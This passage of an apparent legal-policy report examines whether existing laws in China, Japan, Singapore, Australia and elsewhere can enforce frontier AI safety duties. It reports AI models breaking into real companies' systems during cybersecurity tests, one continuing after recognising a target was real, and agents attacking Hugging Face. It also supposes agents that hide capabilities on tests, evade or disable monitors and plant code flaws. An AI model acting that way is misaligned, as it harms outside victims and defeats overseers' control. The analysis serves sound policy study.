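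Developers can also write exceptions into their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change. A customer who had read the framework could hardly claim to have been deceived if OpenAI used the exception.

Complete silence has drawbacks, though. A hospital, bank or government department may refuse to buy a model without written assurances about testing, and can sue for breach of contract if those assurances are false. A company selling shares must describe its main risks. Deception law also covers half-truths, so a developer that advertises its excellent results on child safety while hiding a disastrous result on cyberattacks may mislead customers even if every published sentence is accurate.

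These pressures are strongest on developers that sell to cautious customers or need money from the public. They hardly affect a company that gives its model weights away, relies on a wealthy owner or keeps its best model for internal use. Such a company can avoid deception claims by saying nothing about its safety practices. A legislature can remove that option by requiring every frontier developer to publish those practices, but then the duty to disclose comes from an AI law, and deception law only helps to keep the disclosures accurate.

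## Does computer crime law apply when a model breaks into outside systems?

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests. A person who did the same on purpose would probably have committed a crime in the United States, China, Japan, Singapore or Australia. No authority appears to have charged any of the companies or their staff. The main obstacle is intent, because hacking laws punish people who mean to break in, and no one has shown that anyone at these companies meant to.

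### What the companies disclosed

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. Staff had given Claude models hacking exercises and told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. One model took data and deleted records from a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database. A third broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of an older model.

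Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the first two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the testing firm it used, had known about the open connection.

A Meta model also hacked another company during testing, and Meta blamed a configuration error by Irregular, Gold reported for CNN in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The software developer Willison (2026) noted that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

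OpenAI's largest incident was in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to a complaint by California's attorney general described in YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). In June, OpenAI's agents had entered the Australian Medicare statistics site.

The safety duty at stake is to keep a model under control during testing. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to learn what it can do without them. That is a sensible way to test, but it leaves confinement as the main protection for everyone outside the test.

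### The offence in five countries

The table summarises the basic unauthorised access offence in each country. The American offence is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the Chinese one is in Article 285 of the Criminal Law.

| Country | Access | Lack of authority | Intent or knowledge | Can a company commit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Getting into a computer and obtaining information | No permission, or going beyond it | Access must be intentional | Yes, through its employees |
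| China | Entering a sensitive state system, or taking data from or controlling another system in serious circumstances | Breach of state rules | Intent, which includes knowingly letting the harm happen | Yes |
| Japan | Getting past a computer's access controls over a network | No consent from the administrator or authorised user | Intent | Apparently not, only individuals |
| Singapore | Making a computer do something in order to reach programs or data | No entitlement or consent | Knowledge, and the purpose of gaining unauthorised access | Yes |
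| Australia | Causing access to data behind access controls | No entitlement | Intent to cause the access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | Yes, partly through its culture |

The first two elements would often be easy to prove. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". A prosecutor would still have to show that the data was behind access controls, but OpenAI had conceded much of the rest.

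The mental element is much harder to establish, and related offences also require it. According to AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime*, the Australian offence of impairing data on a storage device requires a person to cause the impairment, intend it and know that it is unauthorised.

### Whose intention counts?

None of these countries treats a model as a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it. A prosecutor may still be able to charge the model's user, because courts can treat software as its user's tool. In 1988 Robert Morris, an American graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. He had not meant to do the damage, but an appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that it was enough that he had intended the program to enter computers without permission.

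The staff who ran the 2026 tests had no such intention, since they wanted the models to break into simulated computers that they were entitled to attack. According to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison captures how serious the conduct was, but it also adds the missing intent, because an employee who did those things would have had intentions of their own.

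A prosecutor also can't easily treat the model's reasoning as the company's. Under American law a company can be guilty of a crime an employee commits on its behalf, but this depends on "the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to an article on Mondaq. One of Anthropic's models identified its target as a real company and carried on. If an engineer had done that, Anthropic might have been in serious legal trouble. Anthropic also found its models "reckless", but that describes the models' behaviour, and a court would ask what the staff knew.

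Carelessness by the staff is usually not enough for a CFAA charge. Some CFAA offences cover damage caused recklessly, or even without fault, but only if the person got into the computer intentionally. Federal prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these intrusions under present law.

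But a developer's position weakens with each incident. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, argued to Johnson that only the first company could say it didn't know its models might do this. Anthropic has since recreated one of its exercises, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, while two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. A company with those figures could hardly call another break-in a surprise if it ran a similar test without checking the internet connection.

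I think Kajunju is right about foreseeability but probably goes too far on the CFAA. American courts normally treat knowing that a model might escape as recklessness, which is different from intending it to enter a particular company's server. The prosecution would have a far better case if an engineer saw the model inside an outside system and let it continue, because the engineer would then have chosen the access, whatever the original plan was.

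China and Japan may be somewhat stricter on this point, because in both countries a person who foresees a criminal result and accepts it can count as acting intentionally. A Chinese developer might have intent if it learned that its model was reaching outside systems and kept the test running because the results were useful. It would not have intent if it wrongly believed the test was sealed.

### Company culture, official orders and smaller fines

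Australia has an unusual rule that could help when prosecutors struggle to find one guilty employee. Under its federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its culture encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance with the law. Culture includes policies and habits in the relevant part of the company.

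A prosecutor could argue that a company had tolerated unauthorised access if its testing team had recorded dozens of escapes, managers had told the team to keep going, and nobody had checked whether the next test was sealed. That argument could be made even if no engineer expected a break-in that day. California alleges something similar about OpenAI. In its complaint, the state says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

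The Australian rule has rarely come before a court, and it might not extend that far. Prosecutors would still have to prove that an employee, officer or agent of the company carried out the physical part of the offence. Starting the test might count as causing the access, but the company would surely dispute this. The offence covers conduct abroad if the result occurs in Australia, so a test run from San Francisco could still be covered.

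The fines would also be modest. The basic Australian offence carries up to two years in prison for an individual, which converts to a fine of about A$200,000 for a company. In Singapore, the fine for a first basic offence is at most S$5,000. American courts can fine a company up to $500,000 for a felony, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. The publicity and the risk of prison for staff would matter more to a frontier developer than any of these fines.

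China has a separate offence for network service providers that refuse to perform their security duties. It could apply to a careless company, but only under several conditions:

- The duty must come from a law or a State Council regulation, so breaching the generative AI measures alone would not be enough.
- A regulator must have ordered the provider to correct the failure, and the provider must have refused.
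- Serious consequences must follow, such as a damaging leak of users' information.

A developer whose model broke into a hospital would not commit this offence if the developer fixed its test environment when told to. It is also unclear whether a company testing a model internally counts as a network service provider. The offence is mainly useful against a company that defies officials after they discover the problem.

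An ordinary fine looks more promising in China. The Cybersecurity Law forbids intrusion into other people's networks, and the police can fine a company up to 1 million yuan when the intrusion is not a crime. Under the country's penalty law, a company avoids an administrative penalty if it can show that it was not at fault, so officials don't have to prove intent as they would in a criminal court. A developer that had never checked its internet connection would struggle to show that. But it could argue that it never "engaged in" an intrusion. The maximum fine is also only a thirtieth of the test's 30 million yuan cost in the earlier example.

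### What victims and states can claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. A civil suit has a lower standard of proof than a criminal case, but the victim must still show a violation of the act, including intentional access. The act excludes claims for the negligent design or manufacture of software. A developer would certainly cite that exclusion, although a victim could reply that the fault lay in how staff ran the test, not in how they built the model.

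Negligence fits the facts better because it does not require intent. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that lawyers expect most civil claims to be for negligence, and that more incidents would make it easier to argue that the developer should have foreseen the harm. Victims would still have to prove their losses. A company that spent a week rebuilding its servers could probably do so, but one that never noticed the intrusion and lost a few hundred database records might have little to claim.

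No victim appears to have publicly claimed damages yet. Some may have settled privately, and others may prefer to get the developer's help with repairs rather than sue.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has gone further than any victim by suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. In the suit, filed on 16 November 2026, he alleges that their failure to contain experimental agents created a public nuisance, a theory that does not require proof that anyone meant to attack Hugging Face. The state wants an injunction, repayment of gains and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

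The penalty alone would be small. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, they would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, they would owe $3.5 million, still less than the cost of the test in the Chinese example. An injunction could matter much more, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it contains its agents and punish it for disobeying. YAC News, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI said California had singled it out for a problem that all the big labs have found. That is a fair response about the break-ins themselves, but a weaker one to the allegation about six weeks of warnings, which would distinguish OpenAI from the other labs if the state can prove it.

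### No charges so far

| Authority | What it did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal authorities | Received a report from Hugging Face | No charges announced |
| Alabama's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer law | No result announced |
| California's attorney general | Subpoenaed OpenAI, then sued it | Civil case pending |
| Australian government | Reviewed the Medicare incident | Reportedly no criminal penalties |

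Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the attack, before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to Above the Law. Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that some legal experts think a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. But federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so the lack of charges after five months does not mean they have decided against bringing them. Internal messages could still show that somebody knew more than the companies have disclosed.

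Alabama began investigating OpenAI in July. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reported that the state was examining whether the company's safety controls and oversight had violated consumer protection law. A subpoena doesn't guarantee much information, though. California says OpenAI answered its subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents.

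Australia seems closer to a final answer. In September, Prime Minister Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November, the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government has not said whether this was because the law did not apply, the evidence was too weak or prosecution was not worthwhile, so the outcome does not settle how a court would rule in a more serious case.

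None of the published incidents appears to involve a named victim in China, Japan or Singapore. Authorities there have had no obvious case to bring, so their inaction doesn't show how they would interpret their laws.

Australia's proposed offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model would not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, though a company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that prosecutors should only have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's systems, without fitting a model's conduct into an older crime.

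A new offence could also make developers less willing to report what their models have done. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents took over the site earlier in 2026 and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. The Australian review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Protection that is too broad could let a company avoid prosecution by reporting first, but if it is too narrow, the company's lawyers may advise it to say nothing about a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed.

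## Which frontier safety duties are left without a workable penalty?

None of the four countries can reliably enforce more than one of the seven duties. China can punish a company that secures its model weights poorly, and Australia can punish one that retaliates against an employee for reporting a danger. For most other breaches, authorities can act only after something else goes wrong, such as a leak of personal data. None of the four requires developers to let in outside evaluators.

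| Duty | China | Japan | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Conditional | None | None | Conditional |
| Following a published safety framework | None | Conditional | None | Conditional |
| Reporting serious incidents | Conditional | None | Conditional | Conditional |
| Securing model weights | Enforceable | None | Conditional | Conditional |
| Keeping models under control in testing and internal use | Conditional | None | Conditional | Conditional |
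| Giving outside evaluators access | None | None | None | None |
| Protecting staff who report dangers | None | Conditional | None | Enforceable |

*Enforceable* means an authority can punish the breach itself. *Conditional* means it can do so only if the breach also harms or endangers another interest the law protects. *None* means no law covers the breach, or the penalty is too small or comes too late to deter a frontier developer.

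The grades cover laws in force in early December 2026, not the bills planned in Japan and Australia. They also rest on the generous assumption that the developer has staff and customers in the country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) includes Japan, Singapore and Australia among the countries where no frontier developer is based. If a developer had no presence in one of those three, most of that country's conditional grades would fall to none.

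### Tests of content and tests of capability

At least two of the four countries have compulsory tests. China requires an assessment for public AI services, and Australia's online safety standard makes some AI services test for child abuse and pro-terror material. Australia's potential fines are much larger, but authorities in either country could punish a company that skipped the tests.

Both tests mainly concern what a product will show the public, so a developer can do well on them by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous questions and by filtering its answers. A test for dangerous capabilities measures what the model can do without those safeguards. Testers might switch them off and measure how much further untrained people get on a laboratory task with the model than with a search engine. This matters because the safeguards won't stop a thief who has taken the weights or an employee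 who uses an unrestricted version.

Official texts very rarely include this kind of comparison, which Schwab and colleagues call human uplift testing. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation they coded, only two include it, one in the European code of practice and one in a British document on how the government's AI Security Institute evaluates models. Singapore publishes many testing methods but doesn't require anyone to use them. Japan requires testing only from companies that sell generative AI to the government.

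Subject matter is therefore the first condition to fail in all four countries. Most of the texts that do ask for a safety test also don't specify what result counts as passing, so an official who gained the power to enforce them would still not know when a developer had failed.

### Promises that are easy to keep

None of the four countries requires a developer to publish a safety framework or to follow one. The closest older laws prohibit false claims to customers, so a developer that publishes nothing does not violate them. If a developer advertises a safety promise and breaks it, Australia's consumer regulator can seek large penalties and Japan's can impose its 3% surcharge.

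The sanction is too weak in the other two, China and Singapore. China's maximum fine for false commercial publicity is 2 million yuan, while the test in the earlier example costs 30 million. Officials can also revoke a business licence in serious cases, but they are very unlikely to close a leading AI company over an advertisement. Singapore's consumer authority normally has to ask a court to stop the practice and does not impose fines itself.

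None of these laws deals with the substance of a framework. If a developer promised to "consider" extra safeguards should its model be able to help someone make a weapon, it could consider them briefly and release the model unchanged without breaking that promise.

### Incidents without a data leak

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. If any part is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only the European Union legally requires providers of general-purpose models to report serious AI incidents.

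Privacy laws in China, Singapore and Australia have all four links, but the event that triggers them is a leak of personal data. China's cybersecurity laws add attacks on networks as a trigger, and those in Singapore and Australia add attacks on critical systems.

If a developer's internal agent copied thousands of customer records to a public website, the company would probably have to report it in all four countries. If staff instead learned from the agent's reasoning that it had recognized a test and hidden what it can do, the company would not have to report it, because no personal data had leaked and no network had failed. Yet this may be the more alarming event. The company usually has no duty to report a near miss either, such as when an engineer stops the agent just before it uploads the records.

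Japan has the duty but lacks a usable penalty, because its privacy commission can usually punish a company only for disobeying an order.

Officials can sometimes adapt a borrowed reporting channel to cover AI without a new statute. Schwab and colleagues note that Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells institutions to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion, and that India's cyber agency includes AI-assisted attacks among the events companies must report within six hours. These additions work because they cover new ways of causing harms the law already recognises. But a model that deceives its testers has not yet caused a harm that any privacy or cybersecurity law recognises.

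Each company also reports only on itself, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in any jurisdiction responsible for combining the reports. If three developers each saw one agent evade a monitor, each might dismiss the incident as a fluke.

### Who pays when weights are stolen?

China's network security duty is the best fit for protecting model weights. In the Anhui case, officials fined a company over stolen business files, and in Henan they fined a hospital before they had found any theft. The law therefore meets the conditions of subject matter and trigger, but its sanction is weak because even the maximum fine is small.

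Even so, a small fine is more effective here than it would be for a skipped test, because a developer already has good reason to guard its weights, which are its most valuable asset. The penalty only has to make up the difference between what the company would spend for its own sake and what public safety requires. That difference is small for weak passwords and forgotten accounts, and Chinese officials can also fine the responsible manager. But the fine is much too small to make a company defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

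The other three countries mostly protect the data and services around the weights. Singapore's privacy commission can fine a large company up to 10% of its local turnover if poor security exposes personal data. Australia's critical infrastructure law covers AI infrastructure only if it serves government or other critical infrastructure, according to The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps*. A data centre hosting tax records would have security duties, but a research cluster holding a frontier model might have none. Japan's privacy law also requires companies to protect personal data, but the penalty is the same weak one that applies to reporting.

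Trade secret law punishes the thief and treats the developer as a victim, although it seems a natural way to protect a developer's weights because they are valuable and secret. China and Japan allow prison sentences of up to ten years in serious cases. Singapore and Australia rely mainly on judge-made rules about breach of confidence, under which the owner sues. Australia also has a specific offence of stealing trade secrets for a foreign government.

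These laws put some pressure on careless owners. In China and Japan, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken measures to keep it secret. If a developer left its weights on an open shared drive and a departing engineer copied them, the engineer's lawyer would argue that the company had never treated them as secret. The developer could lose its case, but that would not help the people the stolen model later harmed. Trade secret law also does not apply to a company that publishes dangerous weights on purpose.

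Trade secret law can work against other safety duties. A developer may cite its trade secrets as a reason to keep evaluators out, or threaten to sue an employee who shows test results to an official.

### Internal use is covered on paper

Control during internal use is better covered than outside evaluation. China's AI rules exclude models that the public can't use, but the older laws make no such exception. If an internal agent with access to customer records leaks them, privacy regulators in China, Singapore and Australia can punish the company for failing to protect the data, whether or not the agent was a product.

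The coverage is limited to personal data. If an agent switches off the software that monitors it, or plants a flaw in the code for the next model, and does so entirely on the company's own servers, it harms no one whom an older law protects. If it breaks into someone else's computers, hacking law fits poorly because it requires intent. China's fine for intrusion avoids that problem but is small.

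The other difficulty is proving a breach. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, studied American and European rules, but their explanation applies just as well in Asia and Australia. When a company sells a model, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only internally produces none of this information, even though it often has fewer safeguards and wider access to company systems. They call this a circular problem, because a regulator needs information to begin oversight and needs oversight powers to get it.

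### Nobody has to let the evaluators in

Outside evaluation is the only duty with the same grade in all four countries. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues coded in official texts, 90 provide for companies to assess themselves and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. The AI safety institutes of Japan, Singapore and Australia have no enforcement powers.

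China's regulators can inspect a public AI service, but their inspectors are not independent evaluators and may not know what to look for. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, in which the people who know how to test frontier models often lack power over developers, and the officials with that power lack the technical skill. It finds that China still has no evaluator clearly empowered to assess frontier risks.

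The skills do exist in China. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But AI Safety in China reports that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. The academy has also published its results without naming the models, so a hospital choosing between two of them could not tell which one did badly.

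Regulators that can compel answers, such as Australia's eSafety Commissioner, can't pass that power to a university laboratory that wants to test a model.

### Does a danger that breaks no law qualify?

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, according to a survey cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that this approach suits frontier AI poorly, because an employee can't report a violation when there is no law to violate. LawAI, a legal think tank, gives the example of Napster, a file-sharing service whose legality was unclear when it started in 1999. A worried employee there could not have known whether a law protecting people who report violations would apply.

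**Australia** avoids the problem. *Information Sheet 247*, guidance from the corporate regulator ASIC, lists "danger to the public" separately from breaches of the law. An employee needs reasonable grounds to suspect the danger, which alarming test results would probably supply. The report can also concern a related company, so an engineer at a developer's Sydney subsidiary could report a danger at its Californian parent. Retaliation is a crime and grounds for a civil penalty, even if the employer only suspects that someone might report.

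Australian law also lets people go to the press in an emergency, but only after they have told an authority. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information concerns "a substantial and imminent danger" to health, safety or the environment (text published by AustLII). A model that could help with a pathogen is certainly a substantial danger, but it is much less clear that the danger is imminent while only the company's engineers can use the model.

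**Japan** recently strengthened its whistleblower law, but it is much narrower. The amendments were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Under the amended text in Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), a manager who dismisses or disciplines an employee for a protected report faces up to six months in prison, and the company faces a fine of up to 30 million yen, or about US$190,000. If the company dismisses or disciplines the employee within a year of the report, the law presumes retaliation. The company can't sue the employee for damage that the report caused, and an agreement not to report is void.

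All this applies only to a "reportable fact", which means an offence under one of the listed laws, or conduct that could lead to an official order that it is an offence to disobey. An engineer who reports careless handling of personal data qualifies, but one who reports a skipped weapons test almost certainly does not, because no listed law requires the test and the AI Promotion Act contains no penalties. The engineer might argue that the company was about to commit professional negligence, which is in the Penal Code, but would then have to say who was about to be killed or injured.

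The AI bill that Japan outlined in November could change this without mentioning whistleblowers. It would punish developers that disobey safety orders. If the government also added the new law to the list, the conduct that led to such an order would become reportable.

Singapore has no general whistleblower statute. Separate laws protect people who report specific problems, such as corruption or unsafe workplaces, but none clearly covers an AI engineer worried about a pathogen.

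**China** also protects whistleblowers subject by subject. Its Work Safety Law, for example, bars employers from dismissing staff who report safety problems. In 2019 the State Council called for generous rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden risks. That wording would suit frontier AI well because a hidden risk need not be illegal, but it comes from a policy document, which can't be used to punish an employer. Unlawfully dismissed employees can usually claim reinstatement or double severance pay, which would barely affect a frontier developer.

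### A developer finds the danger and says nothing

Suppose staff at a frontier developer test a new model and find that it gives serious help with making a biological weapon, including spotting mistakes that would have made an amateur fail. The company cancels the public release and tells nobody outside, then lets 500 engineers keep using the model, without filters, to write code. Nobody steals the weights, the model has no access to personal data, and no one gets hurt. Imagine the company's head office and computers in each of the four countries in turn.

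All four have laws against biological weapons, as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires. These laws cover pathogens, toxins, the equipment to spread them, and people who set out to obtain them. A general-purpose model is none of these, and the company wants it for programming.

In China, the Biosecurity Law also prohibits helping others in any way to obtain a biological weapon, but so far the model has helped only the testers. The generative AI measures don't apply because the public can't use the model. The new ethics rules might have required the company's own committee to review the project. If regulators knew about the model, they could summon the company's head and demand that the engineers stop using it.

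Japanese officials could ask about the model under the AI Promotion Act, and if the company refused to answer, it would break the law but face no penalty. But officials have no reason to ask, because nothing has happened that outsiders could see. The bill outlined in November covers models that could play a central part in a biological attack, but it is aimed at companies that provide AI services, so this company might not be covered by it either.

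Singapore's statute on dangerous biological agents controls who may hold them, and the company holds none. Export controls come closer to applying because they cover technical information sent abroad as well as goods. If the model gave an engineer overseas controlled instructions for producing a pathogen, the company might need a permit, but an engineer who asks only for help with code receives no such instructions.

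Australia's work safety law is the best candidate in any of the four jurisdictions because it requires neither a public release nor an injury. A prosecutor could argue that giving 500 people unfiltered access exposed the public to a risk of death that the company could easily have reduced. No one has tried using the law this way, and the prosecutor would first have to learn about the test.

An Australian engineer could report the result to ASIC with legal protection. ASIC is a corporate regulator, so it would probably have to pass the matter to the AI Safety Institute, which appears to need the company's consent to examine an unreleased model. The company might then face a heavy penalty for sacking the engineer but none for hiding the result.

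A penalty becomes more likely once the facts get worse:

| If this also happens | What an authority could then punish |
|---|---|
| A weak password exposes the weights | Poor network security, in China |
| The model gets access to customer records and leaks them | Poor data protection, in China, Singapore and Australia |
| The company advertises that the model can't help with weapons | A misleading claim, in Japan and Australia |
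| The company releases it as a chatbot without the required content tests | The missing tests, in China and Australia |
| An engineer uses it to make a biological weapon | The engineer's crime, in all four |
| The company sacks an employee for warning officials | Retaliation, in Australia |

None of these penalties is for the original decision to hide the danger and keep using the model.

By running the test, the company has also performed one of the seven duties, but this might count against it later. If someone misused the model and victims sued, the test report would show that the company had known of the danger. A competitor that never ran the test could say it hadn't known. Where no law requires the test, a cautious lawyer might therefore advise against running it.

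### Researchers who would grade this differently

The Japanese column is the most open to challenge. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The expert cited guidance on screening telecommunications suppliers for national security, which did not name its target, though everyone knew who it was. Schwab and colleagues conclude that legal form does not reliably predict how people behave.

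That is convincing for companies that want government contracts. But the government's own working group admitted that some businesses refused to cooperate with investigations under the AI law, and a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

Two sources report fewer testing duties in Australia than the table shows. Schwab and colleagues find no binding duty on developers there to evaluate their models. *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government by the charity Good Ancestors, goes further and says that no regulations require anyone to assess models for dangerous information. Both claims seem slightly too strong, because the online safety standard already requires some services to carry out tests.

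The charity's wider complaint is better supported. It surveyed 64 experts on AI, security, law and policy, and 93% rated Australia's measures against loss of control as inadequate. The figure was 84% for access to dangerous capabilities. The charity campaigns for an Australian AI act, so its respondents may have leaned towards regulation. A chart from Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), ten months before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics site, shows that 11% thought existing measures adequate against unauthorised actions by AI agents.

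Australia comes out best in the table, but experts were still very unhappy with it. Most of its grades are conditional, which is little comfort if the first harm is a catastrophe. Responsibility is also scattered, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* points out that no regulator has the technical capability, mandate or budget to govern frontier risk alone.

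Chinese legal scholars broadly agree that there is a gap but differ on how urgently it needs to be filled. AI Safety in China describes a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences for a law that would make developers monitor and assess "extreme safety risks", including loss of control. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University think open models don't urgently need regulation yet, although a jump in capabilities could quickly change that. They still want a permanent centre to assess the risks, because China has no adequate way to do so now.

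A more basic objection is that the table grades some governments on a task they never took on. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries without a frontier developer may have chosen to govern how people use AI rather than how companies build it. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whom they cite, recommends this approach. The defence is fair for Japan and Singapore, which can't send inspectors to a laboratory in California, but it doesn't apply to China, which has frontier developers of its own. It became harder to make for Australia after the Medicare break-in.

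## Do AI laws with their own penalties do better?

A legislature that writes penalties into an AI law can describe the dangerous conduct directly and have it punished before anyone is hurt. But such laws are new. By early December 2026, only California and the European Union could penalise a frontier developer under one, and neither appears to have done so. When California sued OpenAI in November over its runaway agents, it based the case on much older laws.

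### Five laws and their penalties

Similar laws in California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set, in which New York added an oversight office and Illinois added audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry was heavily involved.

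None of the three laws lists the dangerous capabilities a developer must test for. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, quoted in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

The EU's AI Act leaves developers less choice. Under Article 55, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, whatever the companies have promised. The European Commission can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer that refuses access. None of the other four laws so clearly penalises a developer for shutting out an outside evaluator, though this protects only evaluators sent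 by the Commission. The Act's main limit is that its duties apply only to models that companies place on the European market, so a model that an American developer uses only internally will often fall outside them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and meet some further criteria must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. If a developer breaks that duty, the ministry first orders a correction and can impose a fine only if the developer ignores the order. The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

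| Law | Enforcer | How officials can learn of a breach | Highest penalty | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | Company reports, general subpoena power | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general, alongside a new oversight office | Company reports and filings | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
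| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | Company reports, outside audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Demands for information, tests of the model | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Science ministry | Demands for information, inspections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Early 2027 at the earliest |

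### Four of the five penalties are too small

The American penalties are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they target. Even for a developer just above California's $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million.

The next table is for a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue and includes the EU's data protection fine for comparison. It uses the two gains from the earlier Chinese example: about $4.2 million saved by skipping a test, and about $280 million from reaching the market two months early. The last two columns give the chance of punishment needed to cancel out each gain.

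| Maximum penalty | Cost to the developer | To deter skipping the test | To deter racing to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20,000 | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| California, one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | 0.7% | 47% |
| EU data protection law, 4% of turnover | $800 million | 0.5% | 35% |

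For this developer, the data protection fine is 800 times California's maximum, so an older law can impose a far heavier penalty for mishandling an email address than California's AI law can for breaking a promise about biological weapons. The attorney general could seek a separate penalty for each violation, but it would take five penalties to exceed the cost of the test and more than 280 to exceed the gain from launching early.

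Besides the money, the company may worry that a public finding that it had broken a safety law would embarrass it in front of hospitals, banks and investors. But a finding under a consumer or privacy law would also embarrass it, so AI laws have no special advantage here.

### California's first year

In February 2026, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in how it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it complied.

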